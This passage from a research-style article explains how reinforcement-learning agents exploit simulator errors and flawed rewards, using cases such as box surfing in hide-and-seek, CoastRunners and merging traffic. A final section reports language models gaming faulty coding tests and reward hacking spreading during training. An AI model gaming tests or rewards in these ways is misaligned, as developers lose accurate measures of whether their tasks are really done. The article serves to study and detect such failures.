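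Dharna and colleagues presume that the penalty was a backup in case agents got past the walls. But Baker and colleagues report that the presence of exterior walls varied between episodes, so in some episodes the penalty may have been the only thing discouraging agents from leaving.

The teams then developed the kind of strategies the designers had hoped for. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders built shelters from boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers used ramps to climb in, and 10 million episodes later the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there. Baker and colleagues expected the contest to end there.

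By 380 million episodes, however, the seekers had learned to "surf". A seeker brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box and rode it to the shelter. This worked because an agent moves by applying a force to itself, even when it isn't touching the ground, and grabbing an object binds the agent to it. A seeker that grabs the box beneath it and pushes itself forward therefore takes the box along. A person standing on a real box can't do this, because pushing forward with their feet pushes the box backwards just as hard.

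Baker and colleagues do not report changing the movement rule. The hiders countered surfing by learning to lock all the boxes before the seekers could move, although teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time. Surfing remained one of the six stages of the published game.

The hiders also removed ramps from the game by pushing them into a corner at the right angle, which forced the ramps through the wall. The accounts attribute this to MuJoCo's contact physics but do not give the exact mechanism. Physics engines commonly let objects overlap slightly and then push them apart, so an object forced far enough into a wall may come out on the other side. According to Packt Hub, a technology site that summarised the project, the seekers could launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

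None of the accounts describes a repair to the contact physics. In a simpler version of the game, Baker and colleagues penalised both teams for taking objects outside the play area. This would discourage the hiders' trick without correcting the collision, but they do not say that the trick was why they added the penalty.

### A humanoid on its hips

The rule for ending an episode can also determine which behaviour a policy learns. Simulated walking tasks usually stop when the robot's torso drops below a set height. This saves computing time, and it helps the algorithm recognise good steps because their score excludes the thrashing that follows a fall.

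Sumeet Batra and colleagues removed this rule in an experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe from the researchers' account. Batra's team used an algorithm that searched for many different gaits and sorted them by the fraction of time each foot touched the ground. The team had assumed that a value near zero was impossible, but the humanoid immediately fell over and propelled itself with its hips, keeping its torso and hands in the air and its feet almost entirely off the ground.

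Dharna and colleagues say that the humanoid exploited bugs in the physics code, but they don't identify any. A real robot might also be able to move this way, depending on the strength of its hip motors and the friction between its body and the floor. The case is therefore weak evidence of simulator exploitation, but clearer evidence that the height rule had hidden a group of movements, including any that might depend on faulty physics.

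### StarCraft agents that handed over control

The StarCraft agents exploited the software connecting the learning algorithm to the game. They left their controlled area, so the game's built-in program fought for them. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that the team saw rewards rising and thought the agents were learning to fight, until it looked at their behaviour.

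Running out of the area is much easier to learn than coordinating several units in combat. The designers fixed the problem by changing the boundary logic so that the built-in program no longer intervened. Varying the units' strength or speed would probably not have revealed it, because the built-in program could have fought competently across a wide range of either.

### Why changing friction or mass can miss the fault

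As an invented example, suppose a seeker and the box it stands on weigh 20 kg together, and the seeker can push itself with a force of 100 N. With a floor friction coefficient of 0.2, a 39 N friction force opposes the push, and the pair accelerates at 3.0 m/s². With a coefficient of 0.4, the pair accelerates at 1.1 m/s². Surfing stops only above 0.51. On a physical floor, the box would not move at any of these values.

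Varying friction from 0.2 to 0.4 would slow the seeker, but it would still reach the shelter, so the policy would look robust. In a wider test, surfing would fail at 0.6, but an engineer could easily mistake this for ordinary sensitivity to friction. Changing the box's mass has a similar effect, because a heavier box only slows or stops surfing.

A policy's return J(π, θ) also depends on the simulator's rules, R. A perturbation test changes θ but keeps R fixed, so if an exploit works at every θ tested, the return stays high and the test doesn't reveal the exploit. Domain randomisation has the same limitation, because every sampled world rewards the exploit. Habitat's sliding rule was easier to test because the simulator already had a setting to turn it off.

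Baker and colleagues randomised the number of agents, the boxes, the starting positions and the walls, but they do not list friction or mass among the randomised features. All six stages, including surfing, appeared with the most randomisation. When they removed the walls but kept everything else random, only four stages appeared. With no walls and everything else fixed, there were two. More varied layouts helped the seekers reach the exploit, and the movement rule was the same in every layout.

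### What can reveal the fault

Watching the agents revealed the StarCraft handover, which was not visible in the reward. Summary statistics help less. In hide-and-seek, surfing appeared only as a slight increase in how far boxes moved during the main part of the game. But Baker and colleagues warn that watching agents will become impractical as simulated worlds grow.

Testing in a second physics engine, as is done with walking robots, might expose the ramps going through walls, because engines calculate contact differently. It would probably miss surfing, because the force an agent applies to itself is part of the game's definition, and anyone moving the game to another engine would likely copy it.

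Automatic checks on forces and energy could find some of these faults without a second engine. The accounts of hide-and-seek do not describe such checks, so their usefulness here is inferred from the mechanics. For surfing, a program could add up the external horizontal forces on the seeker and the box. On a real floor, the only such force would be friction, which slows the box down. If the box speeds up instead, the simulator is supplying a force with no physical source. A similar check could record how deeply objects overlap and whether a ramp has crossed a wall.

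An energy check compares the energy a body gains with the work its motors have done. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, an earlier collection of anecdotes, describe simulated swimming creatures that exploited errors in the Euler method, a simple way of calculating motion in small time steps. The method can create energy. For a weight bouncing on a spring, each step of the basic version multiplies the energy by

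1 + (2π × frequency × time step)².

With a time step of 0.01 seconds, a weight that bounces once a second gains 48% in energy over one second. At five bounces a second, its energy grows about 12,000-fold in the same time. A simulator can therefore look acceptable for slow movements while rewarding rapid twitching. Halving the time step cuts the faster weight's gain to about 130-fold, so rerunning a policy with a smaller step is another useful test. An engineer who varies only physical properties would not change the time step, because it is a simulator setting with no true value in the world.

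Force limits help when an exploit needs more force than a real motor could supply, but they would not reliably stop surfing. In the example, halving the seeker's force to 50 N stops the box at a friction coefficient of 0.4, but at 0.2 the box still accelerates at 0.5 m/s². A better repair would apply an equal and opposite force to whatever the agent is standing on. Agents could then still walk up ramps, but an agent standing on a box could no longer move it by pushing forward.

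### A circuit that picked up radio signals

Testing on physical equipment avoids errors in the physics engine, but a laboratory has its own peculiarities. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, from ten transistors and no capacitors. The target frequency was 25,000 cycles per second. An evolutionary algorithm set programmable switches on a circuit board to connect the transistors in different ways, then scored each physical circuit.

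In preliminary experiments, the algorithm made no progress when the researchers rewarded only oscillation, because a working oscillator is very unlikely to arise by chance. They therefore also rewarded strong output, even if it was only noise. In 10 of 20 runs, the algorithm produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency.

Some other circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. They used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified radio signals from nearby computers. These signals stayed stable enough during the 2-millisecond measurement to earn a high score. This was partly a flaw in the scoring rule, which rewarded amplified noise, but the circuits could exploit it only because the room contained a signal to amplify.

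Even circuits that oscillated could depend on their surroundings. Some stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. In earlier experiments, circuits had worked only while the measuring oscilloscope was connected, because current flowed to ground through it. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the output frequency by up to 30%.

These changes were perturbation tests on hardware, and they exposed dependencies that repeating the original test would have missed. A robot that succeeds in one laboratory may similarly depend on its floor, lighting or power supply. Simulation could not replace these tests, because the simulated oscillators failed to oscillate even when the researchers included all the stray capacitance they expected in the physical circuit.

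Bird and Layzell saw this behaviour as useful as well as a nuisance, because they wanted to know how new senses evolve. A circuit can acquire a new sense only if it is free to respond to signals that the designer did not plan for. Restricting the circuits would have made them easier to understand but would also have prevented them from evolving new senses.

### What anecdotes can establish

A single well-documented case can prove that an exploit is possible and show how it works. The description of surfing is specific enough for another designer to look for the same movement rule. Cases from different methods suggest that a problem is not limited to one algorithm. For example, Dharna and colleagues compare the humanoid to a six-legged robot that an evolutionary algorithm had trained to move upside down without using its feet.

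Anecdotes can't show how often exploits occur. Dharna and colleagues asked researchers for stories in which AI had surprised its creators, especially in ways that might seem unsafe, and approached some people they thought would have one. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection. Neither group counted the projects in which nothing surprising happened. The 26 cases in Dharna and colleagues' newer collection could have been gathered whether exploits occurred in one project in two or one in a hundred, so they don't support the group's claim that such behaviour is the rule rather than the exception.

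OpenAI, which ran the hide-and-seek project, also says that agents exploit their environments "quite often", but gives no count. Lehman and colleagues point out that researchers often fix a bug without reporting it, so the published record could understate the problem.

Details can also change in retelling. Dharna and colleagues say that endless running meant the hiders always won. According to Packt Hub's summary, the hiders learned to run endlessly only in rare cases. Both accounts mention the missing boundary, but they give very different impressions of how often training led to the exploit.

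## Telling exploitation from ordinary modelling error

Surfing on a box is easy to recognise as an exploit when watched, because no real box moves that way. Most evidence is harder to interpret. If a simulated robot succeeds less often when the floor becomes slippery, it may have learned to rely on grip that the real floor lacks, or a slippery floor may be harder for any robot. A perturbation test can't separate these explanations without a control, a second policy trained at the changed parameter value.

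### Splitting the drop in return

Let J*(θ) be the highest return that any policy can achieve with parameters θ. Suppose π₀ is the best policy at the nominal parameters θ₀, and a perturbation test moves the parameters to θ₁. The drop in its return is then

J(π₀, θ₀) − J(π₀, θ₁) = [J*(θ₀) − J*(θ₁)] + [J*(θ₁) − J(π₀, θ₁)].

The unavoidable part, J*(θ₀) − J*(θ₁), is the fall in the best achievable return. The avoidable part, J*(θ₁) − J(π₀, θ₁), is what the old policy loses because training tuned it to the old value. This part can't be negative, because J*(θ₁) is the highest return any policy can achieve at θ₁.

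In a realistic task J*(θ₁) is unknown, so we have to estimate it with the return of a retrained policy. If retraining goes badly, the estimate of the avoidable part will be too small. This happened with Monaci and colleagues' small navigation network. The agent trained only without sliding did 23 points worse than the agent trained only with sliding, which would make the avoidable part negative. An agent trained first with sliding and then without it did 11 points better than the agent trained only with sliding, so at least 11 points were avoidable.

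Di Castro Shashua, Di Castro and Mannor (2021), in *Sim and Real*, ran this control while studying how to combine simulated and real training data. A robot arm had to push a box across a table to a target. They used two simulations that differed only in the friction between box and table, and one stood in for the real world. A policy trained only in the other simulation failed in the "real" one. Training in the "real" simulation instead produced a policy that succeeded in 90% of test episodes after about 20,000 training episodes and in all of them after about 40,000, so the task was still solvable and the failure was avoidable.

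The failed transfer does not show that the policy exploited the simulator. The training friction was much higher than the "real" friction, which does not obviously make pushing easier. The policy may have learned a push that suits a rough table. The researchers also searched for friction values at which transfer would fail, so the result can't be used to estimate how often it fails.

### The split for the two-speed trading plan

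The plan that profits from Tsaknaki and colleagues' impact formula is simple enough to split exactly. The figures below are recalculated from their formulas and do not appear in their paper. The old plan keeps the same order sizes for every value of the temporary impact κ, while the re-optimised plan uses the best sizes for each value.

| | κ halved | κ as assumed | κ doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old plan | +0.00168 | +0.00104 | −0.00023 |
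| Re-optimised plan | +0.00243 | +0.00104 | +0.00045 |
| Shortfall of the old plan | 0.00075 | 0 | 0.00068 |

Doubling κ reduces what the old plan earns by 0.00127. About 0.00060 of this loss is unavoidable, because even a plan re-optimised for the doubled κ earns only 0.00045. Re-optimising would avoid the other 0.00068 (the two parts don't sum exactly because of rounding).

This comparison covers only plans with two order sizes, and the numerical optimiser found more profitable plans. But the proportions are the same for those plans as long as no order reaches the cap of 15 units, because the gain and the temporary cost scale with order size in the same way in every plan. Doubling κ cuts the best achievable profit to 43% of its old value, and the old best plan, left unchanged, makes a loss equal to 22% of its former profit.

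### What the split leaves undecided

An avoidable loss shows that a policy is tuned to a parameter value, but not that the value is wrong. If κ is half what the trader assumed, the old plan earns more than expected, which isn't exploitation, yet it still falls 0.00075 short of the best plan. The split for a doubled κ would be the same whether the true κ was 0.0003 or 0.0006, so the trader has to measure the market to find out which is right.

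The unavoidable part can still include gains from exploitation. Suppose the error lies in the shape of the impact curve, and the designer corrects it by setting the exponent δ to 1. The old plan now loses 0.00106, and the best policy is not to trade. Because no policy can earn the original 0.00104 profit in the corrected market, the split counts all of it as unavoidable, even though it is the false profit produced by the error. Similarly, the split counts the 2.5 m/s that the car on the bend gained from the wrong friction value as unavoidable. The avoidable part in that example is the harm done by leaving the road when a slower car would have stayed on it.

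### Further signs of exploitation

One sign of exploitation is that the policy loses more when the parameter is perturbed in the pessimistic direction. The car trained at a friction of 0.9 leaves the road at 0.8, where it could have driven at 19.8 m/s. At a friction of 1.0, it is only 1.1 m/s slower than it could be. This is weak evidence, because a car trained at the correct friction shows the same pattern. An exploit can also be present without this asymmetry, as in the trading plan, whose shortfall is about as large when κ halves as when it doubles. The direction of the losses matters most when a measurement shows that the true value lies on the side where the policy fails.

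Behaviour that no expert would accept is more suggestive of exploitation, but experts can be wrong. Dharna and colleagues describe how Libratus, a poker program, would sometimes bet everything it had on a pot of 100 to 200 dollars. Good players had long avoided such bets, which they associated with bad play. Libratus beat top professionals in 2017, and large overbets have since become much more popular in high-stakes games. AlphaGo's 37th move in one of its Go games similarly baffled spectators. Neither surprise can have come from wrong physics, because the rules of poker and Go are the same in training as in play.

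Experts may also object to a behaviour because it is risky. Diplodocus, Meta's program for a version of the board game Diplomacy without negotiation, played Germany as a naval power and left its western border weak. This worked well, but an experienced player told Dharna and colleagues that he was still unwilling to copy the full opening. Dharna and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning favours strategies with a high average reward and little margin for bad luck. The car driving at exactly the right limit for a dry road also has little margin, so it would alarm an expert even though it exploits no error in the simulator.

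Physical impossibility is a better criterion than strangeness. When a policy does something impossible, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends first checking whether a scripted policy can reproduce it. If a few hand-written commands send a robot sliding along a wall, the fault is in the simulator and can be studied without further training. The two-speed plan is such a script for the simulated market. A script shows only what the simulator allows, so someone still has to compare that behaviour with the real system.

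The most informative sign of exploitation is a gain that disappears when one setting is corrected. The trading profit disappears when δ is set to 1 but only shrinks when κ is doubled, which suggests that the profit comes from the shape of the impact curve. The corrected value needs independent support, because a large enough change to almost any parameter will eliminate a policy's return. Turning off Habitat's sliding rule has that support, since a real robot stops when it hits a wall. Setting δ to 1 has weaker support because researchers disagree about the shape of permanent impact.

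### A drop without an exploit

An experiment with recorded motions shows that a perturbation test can be misleading. In *APEX*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot arm insert a peg into a hole with 3 mm of clearance around it. The arm replayed movements that a motion planner had computed in advance, using an ordinary control loop deliberately set a little too soft. They then raised the dry friction in the joints in steps, from 0 to 30 on the simulator's scale, without changing the motions.

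Success fell from 20% to 7% when joint friction was increased. Nobody had optimised the motions against joint friction, so they can't have exploited a low value of it. The arm followed its commands less accurately, with the typical error rising from 20.6 to 26.4 milliradians (about 1.2° to 1.5°). Changing the inertia of the motors' rotors left success between 20% and 23%.

Friction may not have caused the drop in success. The paper does not give the number of episodes per setting for this test, but all the percentages are consistent with 30, the number in a related test. If there were 30 episodes here too, the arm succeeded 6 times without friction and twice at the highest friction, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rise in tracking error is stronger evidence that friction mattered.

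Zhao and colleagues also tested a correction layer that adjusts the commands as the arm falls behind. With it, success was 80% without friction and 87% at the highest friction, so friction had not made the task harder for a better controller. The replayed motions succeeded less often than the corrected ones, by 60 percentage points without friction and 80 at the highest friction. Under the split, the whole drop was therefore avoidable, even though exploitation was impossible. The result also depends on which controllers the comparison includes. If the control loop had to stay unchanged, some or all of the drop might have been unavoidable.

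### Linked and missing parameters

Some parameters have to change together. If δ in the impact formula is raised from 0.1 to 1 while the coefficient θ stays fixed, the plan's small purchases move the price 78% less, so the test changes the strength of impact as well as its shape. Tsaknaki and colleagues refit θ for every value of δ they try when they estimate the parameters.

Applying their fitting formula to noise-free data gives a θ of about 0.00015 for a straight line, instead of 0.0001. The old plan then loses 0.00096 rather than 0.00106, and every round trip still loses money. The conclusion holds here, but it might not in a simulator where two errors had been cancelling each other out.

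Changing several parameters at once, by contrast, makes it harder to tell which one caused a failure. The friction setting in Di Castro Shashua and colleagues' simulator consists of five numbers for sliding, twisting and rolling, and three of them differed between the two simulations. The experiment therefore can't show which kind of friction caused the failure.

Other errors have no parameter to change. Cha and colleagues point out that simplified motor models leave out effects found in real joints, such as friction that varies with speed in a complicated way, gears whose response depends on their recent movement, and motor torque that ripples with the rotor's angle. Some simulators also don't allow the softness of contacts to change during training.

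### The cost of retraining and the order of the tests

Each training run in the box-pushing experiment took about two hours on eight processor cores. Testing ten parameters, each at one higher and one lower value, with ten training runs per value to average out luck, would take 200 runs. That is almost 17 days on the same machine, without testing any combinations of parameters. Muratore and colleagues skipped a similar check on the Ball-Balancer because it would have taken too long. Testing on a physical robot would involve much more wear and supervision.

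It therefore makes sense to run the cheap tests first:

1. Measure the true value of each parameter, or at least put bounds on it. Include rules that are either on or off, such as sliding.
2. Run the trained policy, unchanged, at values within those bounds. Change linked parameters together.
3. Where the return drops, watch what the policy does and try to reproduce it with a script.
4. Retrain at the changed value several times, keep the best policy, and split the drop.
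5. Check whether the retrained policy recovers the original gain in some other way. If it can't, and the new value is closer to the truth, the gain came from the error.

Step 4 takes a fraction of a second for the trading plan because a formula gives the best order sizes. It is the slowest step for most robots, but the first three steps may already have distinguished exploitation from ordinary modelling error.

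### The cases compared

| Case | Error in the simulator | Behaviour | Revealing test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round trips in a simulated market | Concave permanent impact (probably wrong) | Small purchases, then a large sale | Setting δ to 1, by calculation only | Impact formulas that rule out the profit |
| Stock trading at a flat cost | Cost per dollar does not rise with order size | Trading 19% of the portfolio a day | Retraining with size-dependent costs | The same costs, plus tuning |
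| Ball-Balancer | Unknown; friction suspected | Not identified | Running on the real machine | Randomised parameters |
| Indoor navigation | Robots slide along walls | Driving into walls and getting stuck without sliding | Turning sliding off | Further training without sliding |
| Jumping humanoid | Motors too ideal (suspected) | Higher jumps that fail on landing | Running on the real robot | Motor correction learned from recordings |
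| Learned copy of Doom | Wrong predictions about fireballs | Movements that make fireballs vanish | Playing the real game | More random predictions |
| Learned model of a four-legged robot | No falls in the training data | High simulated return, then constant falls | Running in a separate physics model | Penalty for uncertain predictions, with mixed results |
| Hide-and-seek | Agents can push themselves while standing on a box | Surfing over walls | Watching the agents | None reported |

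In several of these cases, including the copy of Doom, a different policy did well where the first one failed, so part of the loss was avoidable. We can't divide the flat-cost traders' loss into avoidable and unavoidable parts, because Abbade and Costa never ran those traders under the new costs.

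## How simulator exploitation relates to reward hacking

The flat-cost trading agents were trained in a faulty simulator, whereas other policies fail because of a flawed reward. In both cases, training optimizes a different quantity from the one the designer cares about, but detecting the two faults requires different tests.

### A definition that covers both

In 2022, Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they describe as the first formal definition of reward hacking. They compare the true reward, which reflects what the designer wants, with a proxy, which is the reward used in training. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

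proxy return of π < proxy return of π′, and true return of π > true return of π′.

Changing from π to π′ then raises the proxy return and lowers the true return.

One example is a household robot that can clean any combination of attic, bedroom and kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point. A proxy reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally ignores the kitchen but is not hackable, because a combination with a lower proxy score is never worth more to the owner than one with a higher proxy score.

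Skalse and colleagues keep the environment fixed and compare two rewards. The same inequalities can describe a simulator if the proxy return is J(π, θ₀), the return at the nominal parameters, and the true return is J(π, θ₁). Their paper does not make this extension to dynamics. The simulated bend is hackable in this sense because speeding up from 18.5 to 21.0 m/s raises the simulated return but makes the real car crash.

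Almost every other simulator is also hackable by this standard. Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies may choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies the same way the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. Their proof assumes a single environment, but a simple argument gives a similar result for simulators.

Suppose policies A, B and C earn 10, 20 and 30 in the simulator and 10, 15 and 30 in the real world. The simulator ranks them correctly. A fourth policy that follows C in 45% of episodes and A in the rest averages 19 in both. B earns more than this mixture in the simulator (20 against 19) but less in the real world (15 against 19). Mixing policies always produces such a reversal somewhere, unless real returns plotted against simulated returns form a straight line that does not slope downwards. To rule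 out reversals, the correlation that Kadian and colleagues measured would have to be exactly 1 across all possible policies.

The definition is therefore too strict to separate good simulators from bad ones. Skalse and colleagues concede that it is arguably too strict for rewards too, and that a hackable proxy may never be hacked. They suggest ignoring reversals where the true returns differ by less than a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 5 points, the simulator in the example would pass.

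### Splitting the gap in two

A policy may face a wrong reward and wrong dynamics at the same time. Let J_P be its return under the proxy reward and J_R its return under the true reward. The total gap between the return seen in training and the return that matters is

J_P(π, θ₀) − J_R(π, θ₁) = [J_P(π, θ₀) − J_R(π, θ₀)] + [J_R(π, θ₀) − J_R(π, θ₁)].

The first bracketed term, the reward term, measures the effect of the wrong reward inside the simulator. The second, the dynamics term, measures the effect of the wrong dynamics under the true reward. This split needs no retraining, unlike the split into avoidable and unavoidable losses, but it does require a measure of the true goal.

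Suppose the true return is the car's speed if it stays on the road and −100 otherwise. The car's top speed is 40 m/s and the true friction is 0.7.

| Flaw | Speed (m/s) | Proxy return in simulator | True return in simulator | True return in world | Reward term | Dynamics term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friction set to 0.9 | 21.0 | 21 | 21 | −100 | 0 | 121 |
| No crash penalty | 40.0 | 40 | −100 | −100 | 140 | 0 |
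| Both | 40.0 | 40 | −100 | −100 | 140 | 0 |

When both flaws are present, the missing crash penalty hides the friction error, which contributes nothing to the gap because the car already leaves the road in the simulator. If an engineer then adds the penalty, the car slows to 21.0 m/s and the friction error starts to contribute to the gap.

A large reward term is not always harmful. If the proxy counted speed in kilometres per hour rather than metres per second, the car would earn 75.6 instead of 21.0 for the same driving, but the difference of 54.6 would not affect the policy. Subtracting one reward from the other is meaningful only if both are on the same scale.

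Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, gives an example in which the whole gap comes from the reward. A simulated robot on a grid of 25 cells can carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug. The training reward depends on how many cells look clean to a sensor, while the true reward counts deliveries to the bin. Osei proves that, over an episode,

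proxy gain = deliveries + patches covered + patches picked up but never delivered.

The covered and undelivered patches account for the whole gap. A robot trained on the sensor's reward delivered nothing. Osei then penalised both kinds of cheating, trained for longer and added demonstrations of honest cleaning, which made up half of each training batch. The new robot delivered two of the four patches and covered none. Because Osei made all three changes at once, the experiment does not show the effect of the penalty alone. Training and testing used the same grid and rules, so the dynamics term was zero throughout.

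### A boat that never finishes the race

A well-known example of a flawed reward comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players are meant to finish the race, but they score points by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to maximise this score. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players.

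Changing the water's drag would probably not have exposed that the boat circles for points instead of finishing the race. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an episode lasts 120 seconds and that each circle takes 6 seconds and earns 300 points. The boat completes 20 circles and scores 6,000, while a human who finishes the race scores 5,000. If extra drag makes each circle take 10% longer, the boat still scores about 5,450. A perturbation test would show only this modest drop, so the policy would look robust even though it never finishes a race at any level of drag.

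A much larger change might make the circle too wide for the lagoon or spoil the timing. The score would then collapse, but, as with surfing on a box, the collapse would not reveal the flaw. Changing the course might do more to expose it, since Dharna and colleagues think the boat would probably not have learned to circle forever if the targets had been laid out slightly differently or the course had no lagoon. They conclude that designers have to consider a reward together with its environment.

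Counting finished races exposes the flawed reward with no change to the game. But counting crashes would miss the friction error on the bend, because the car never crashes in the faulty simulator. Finding a flawed reward therefore calls for a separate measure of the real goal, while finding flawed dynamics calls for changing the simulator's parameters. A team that runs only one of these checks can miss the other flaw.

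The separate measure is most useful if training does not optimise it. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling, but feedback used as a reward is another proxy. In an experiment described by Dharna and colleagues, people watched a robot hand on a screen and judged whether it was grasping an object. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers solved this by adding visual depth cues. Human judges might also miss wrong physics, since a simulated car that rounds a bend slightly too fast looks like a car driving well.

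### Do more capable agents exploit more?

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran an early systematic test of whether more capable agents exploit flawed rewards more. They designed nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks. For each reward, they trained policies with neural networks of different sizes. The largest network had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the task. They measured each policy's return under both the flawed reward and the true one.

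| Task | Flawed rewards tested | True return fell in larger networks | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| COVID restrictions | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin dosing | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In one traffic task, the policy controlled cars joining a motorway. The true goal was to shorten journeys, but the policy was rewarded for the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks let their cars merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Networks above a certain size stopped their cars on the slip road. The far more numerous cars already on the motorway could then drive faster, so the average speed rose, but the average journey took much longer because the stopped cars never arrived.

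Pan and colleagues call such sudden changes in behaviour phase transitions. Because of these transitions, tests on weaker policies are a poor guide to what stronger ones will do.

The researchers also tested measures of capability other than network size. In Riverraid, longer training first raised the true return and then lowered it, though larger networks had caused no such drop. In the traffic task, finer control of acceleration left the proxy return roughly unchanged but reduced the true return. More testing for infections, which gave the COVID policy better information, tended to reduce its true return slightly.

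The COVID and insulin results depend on how the true reward is defined, which is debatable. The larger COVID network imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. It counts as worse only because the true reward includes a penalty for the political backlash from restricting people before an outbreak is visible. The larger insulin network reduced the patient's health risk but made treatment more expensive. The traffic result is the clearest failure, since hardly anyone would want cars held on a slip road indefinitely.

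Most of the flawed rewards correlated positively with the true reward, but the correlation was lower for fully trained policies than for policies at the start of training. This suggests that a good correlation between simulated and real results among weak policies may not hold for policies trained much further.

Pan and colleagues varied the rewards but not the dynamics, so their results do not show whether stronger optimisation also increases simulator exploitation. They do mention one case of it, in which some Riverraid agents, rewarded for surviving a long time while shooting little, used a bug that stopped their plane at the start of a level while the game carried on. Pan and colleagues do not relate this to network size.

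Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) argue in *Specification gaming* that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss. The loophole need not be in the reward, so there is reason to expect a similar effect with simulator errors. Fey and colleagues' humanoid fits this argument, because its policy worked on the real robot until further training rewarded higher jumps.

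Li and colleagues' learned simulator shows that more training doesn't always widen the gap. But that simulator kept receiving new data, which could correct its errors, whereas the errors in a fixed simulator remain throughout training.

One could test directly whether capability increases exploitation by training networks of several sizes in a simulator with one known parameter error, then running each policy at both the wrong and the correct value. If it does, the larger networks should get more reward at the wrong value and less at the correct one. Comparing them with networks trained at the correct value would show whether the larger ones had just learned badly.

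### Where the boundary lies

Researchers distinguish reward hacking from simulator exploitation in different ways. The definition by Skalse and colleagues covers only differences in reward. Krakovna and colleagues use a much broader definition, in which a task's specification includes the choice of training environment, so they count exploiting simulator bugs as specification gaming. One of their examples is a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground.

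In their view, the underlying problem is that the designer assumed something false, which can also happen outside a simulator. For example, a system that directs real traffic might exploit a software fault in the road network that its designers assumed did not exist.

Dharna and colleagues call the boundary between the two fuzzy. They classify the hiders that ran away forever as a case of a flawed environment, because the fix changed the environment as well as the reward. They classify Bird and Layzell's radio circuit the same way, but Skalse and colleagues list it as an example of a badly chosen proxy.

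Splitting the gap into two parts does not settle such disputes, because the size of each part can depend on which is measured first. Suppose the car on the bend has a top speed of 20 m/s, the simulated friction is 0.9 and the reward has no crash penalty. The car drives at 20 m/s, which keeps it on the road in the simulator but takes it off the road in the real world. Its true return is 20 in the simulator and −100 in the real world, so the formula attributes the whole gap of 120 to the dynamics.

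If we instead change the dynamics first and the reward second, the whole gap comes from the reward change. The proxy ignores crashes, so the proxy return is 20 under both sets of dynamics.

The car learns to drive at 18.5 m/s only if the engineer both corrects the friction and adds the crash penalty. If the engineer corrects only the friction, crashing still carries no penalty, so the car doesn't learn to slow down. If the engineer adds only the penalty, the car never crashes in the simulator and so never incurs it.

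When choosing a test, it is more useful to ask whether the behaviour already fails at the real goal inside the simulator. The StarCraft agents that handed over control did fail by that standard, because the learned policy was not doing the fighting. Separately measuring how often the learned policy was in control would have caught this, even though Dharna and colleagues class the case as a flawed environment.

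### Specification gaming in language models

Language models can also score well in ways their developers did not intend. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models in eight settings that allowed this. In two, the model had to write a program that passed a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer. A model gamed the specification if its program passed every test, including the faulty one. Other settings involved tasks such as recording sales or answering customers.

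The researchers tested leading models that newer versions have since replaced, and all of them gamed the specification at least sometimes in most settings. They also compared four openly available models with versions trained to reason by reinforcement learning. The training raised the rate of gaming in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. On average, the rate rose by 301% in the coding settings and by 43% in the others.

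Part of this increase may reflect greater ability rather than a greater tendency to cheat, because the earlier models sometimes could not get far enough in the harder tasks to exploit them. Letting models reason for longer had a weaker effect. All six models tested this way gamed the tasks more at high reasoning effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three. Telling a model not to exploit a particular weakness, or allowing it to give up, reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it.

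In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied how reward hacking spreads during training by recording 325 runs in which small language models learned to solve coding problems whose grading had a loophole. Models that cheated more at the start did not necessarily get to cheating on half their attempts sooner. Models given more attempts per problem did, probably because training had more chances to find and reinforce a rare exploit.

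Deng and colleagues also built a simulator of the training process and used it to choose the order of the coding problems. A search like this can itself exploit the simulator's errors, but they checked the chosen orders in real training runs, where cheating took 96.6% longer to become dominant.

In both robotics and language models, the real goal needs a separate measure, and stronger training may find more loopholes. But a coding environment has no friction coefficient to vary. It actually runs the program, so when a program passes a faulty test, the pass is real and the flaw is in what the test rewards.

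When a program has been written to satisfy a faulty test, the closest equivalent to perturbing a simulator's parameters is to correct or replace the test and run the same program again. The program will then fail. Physical measurements can limit which friction values to try in a simulator, but they can't limit which tests to try on a program.

Environments with simulated people are more like robot simulators. In the customer-service setting used by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, other language models play the customers. A model trained with these customers could learn to please them in ways that would not work on real people. Varying how patient or demanding the simulated customers are would be a perturbation test much like varying friction in a robot simulator.
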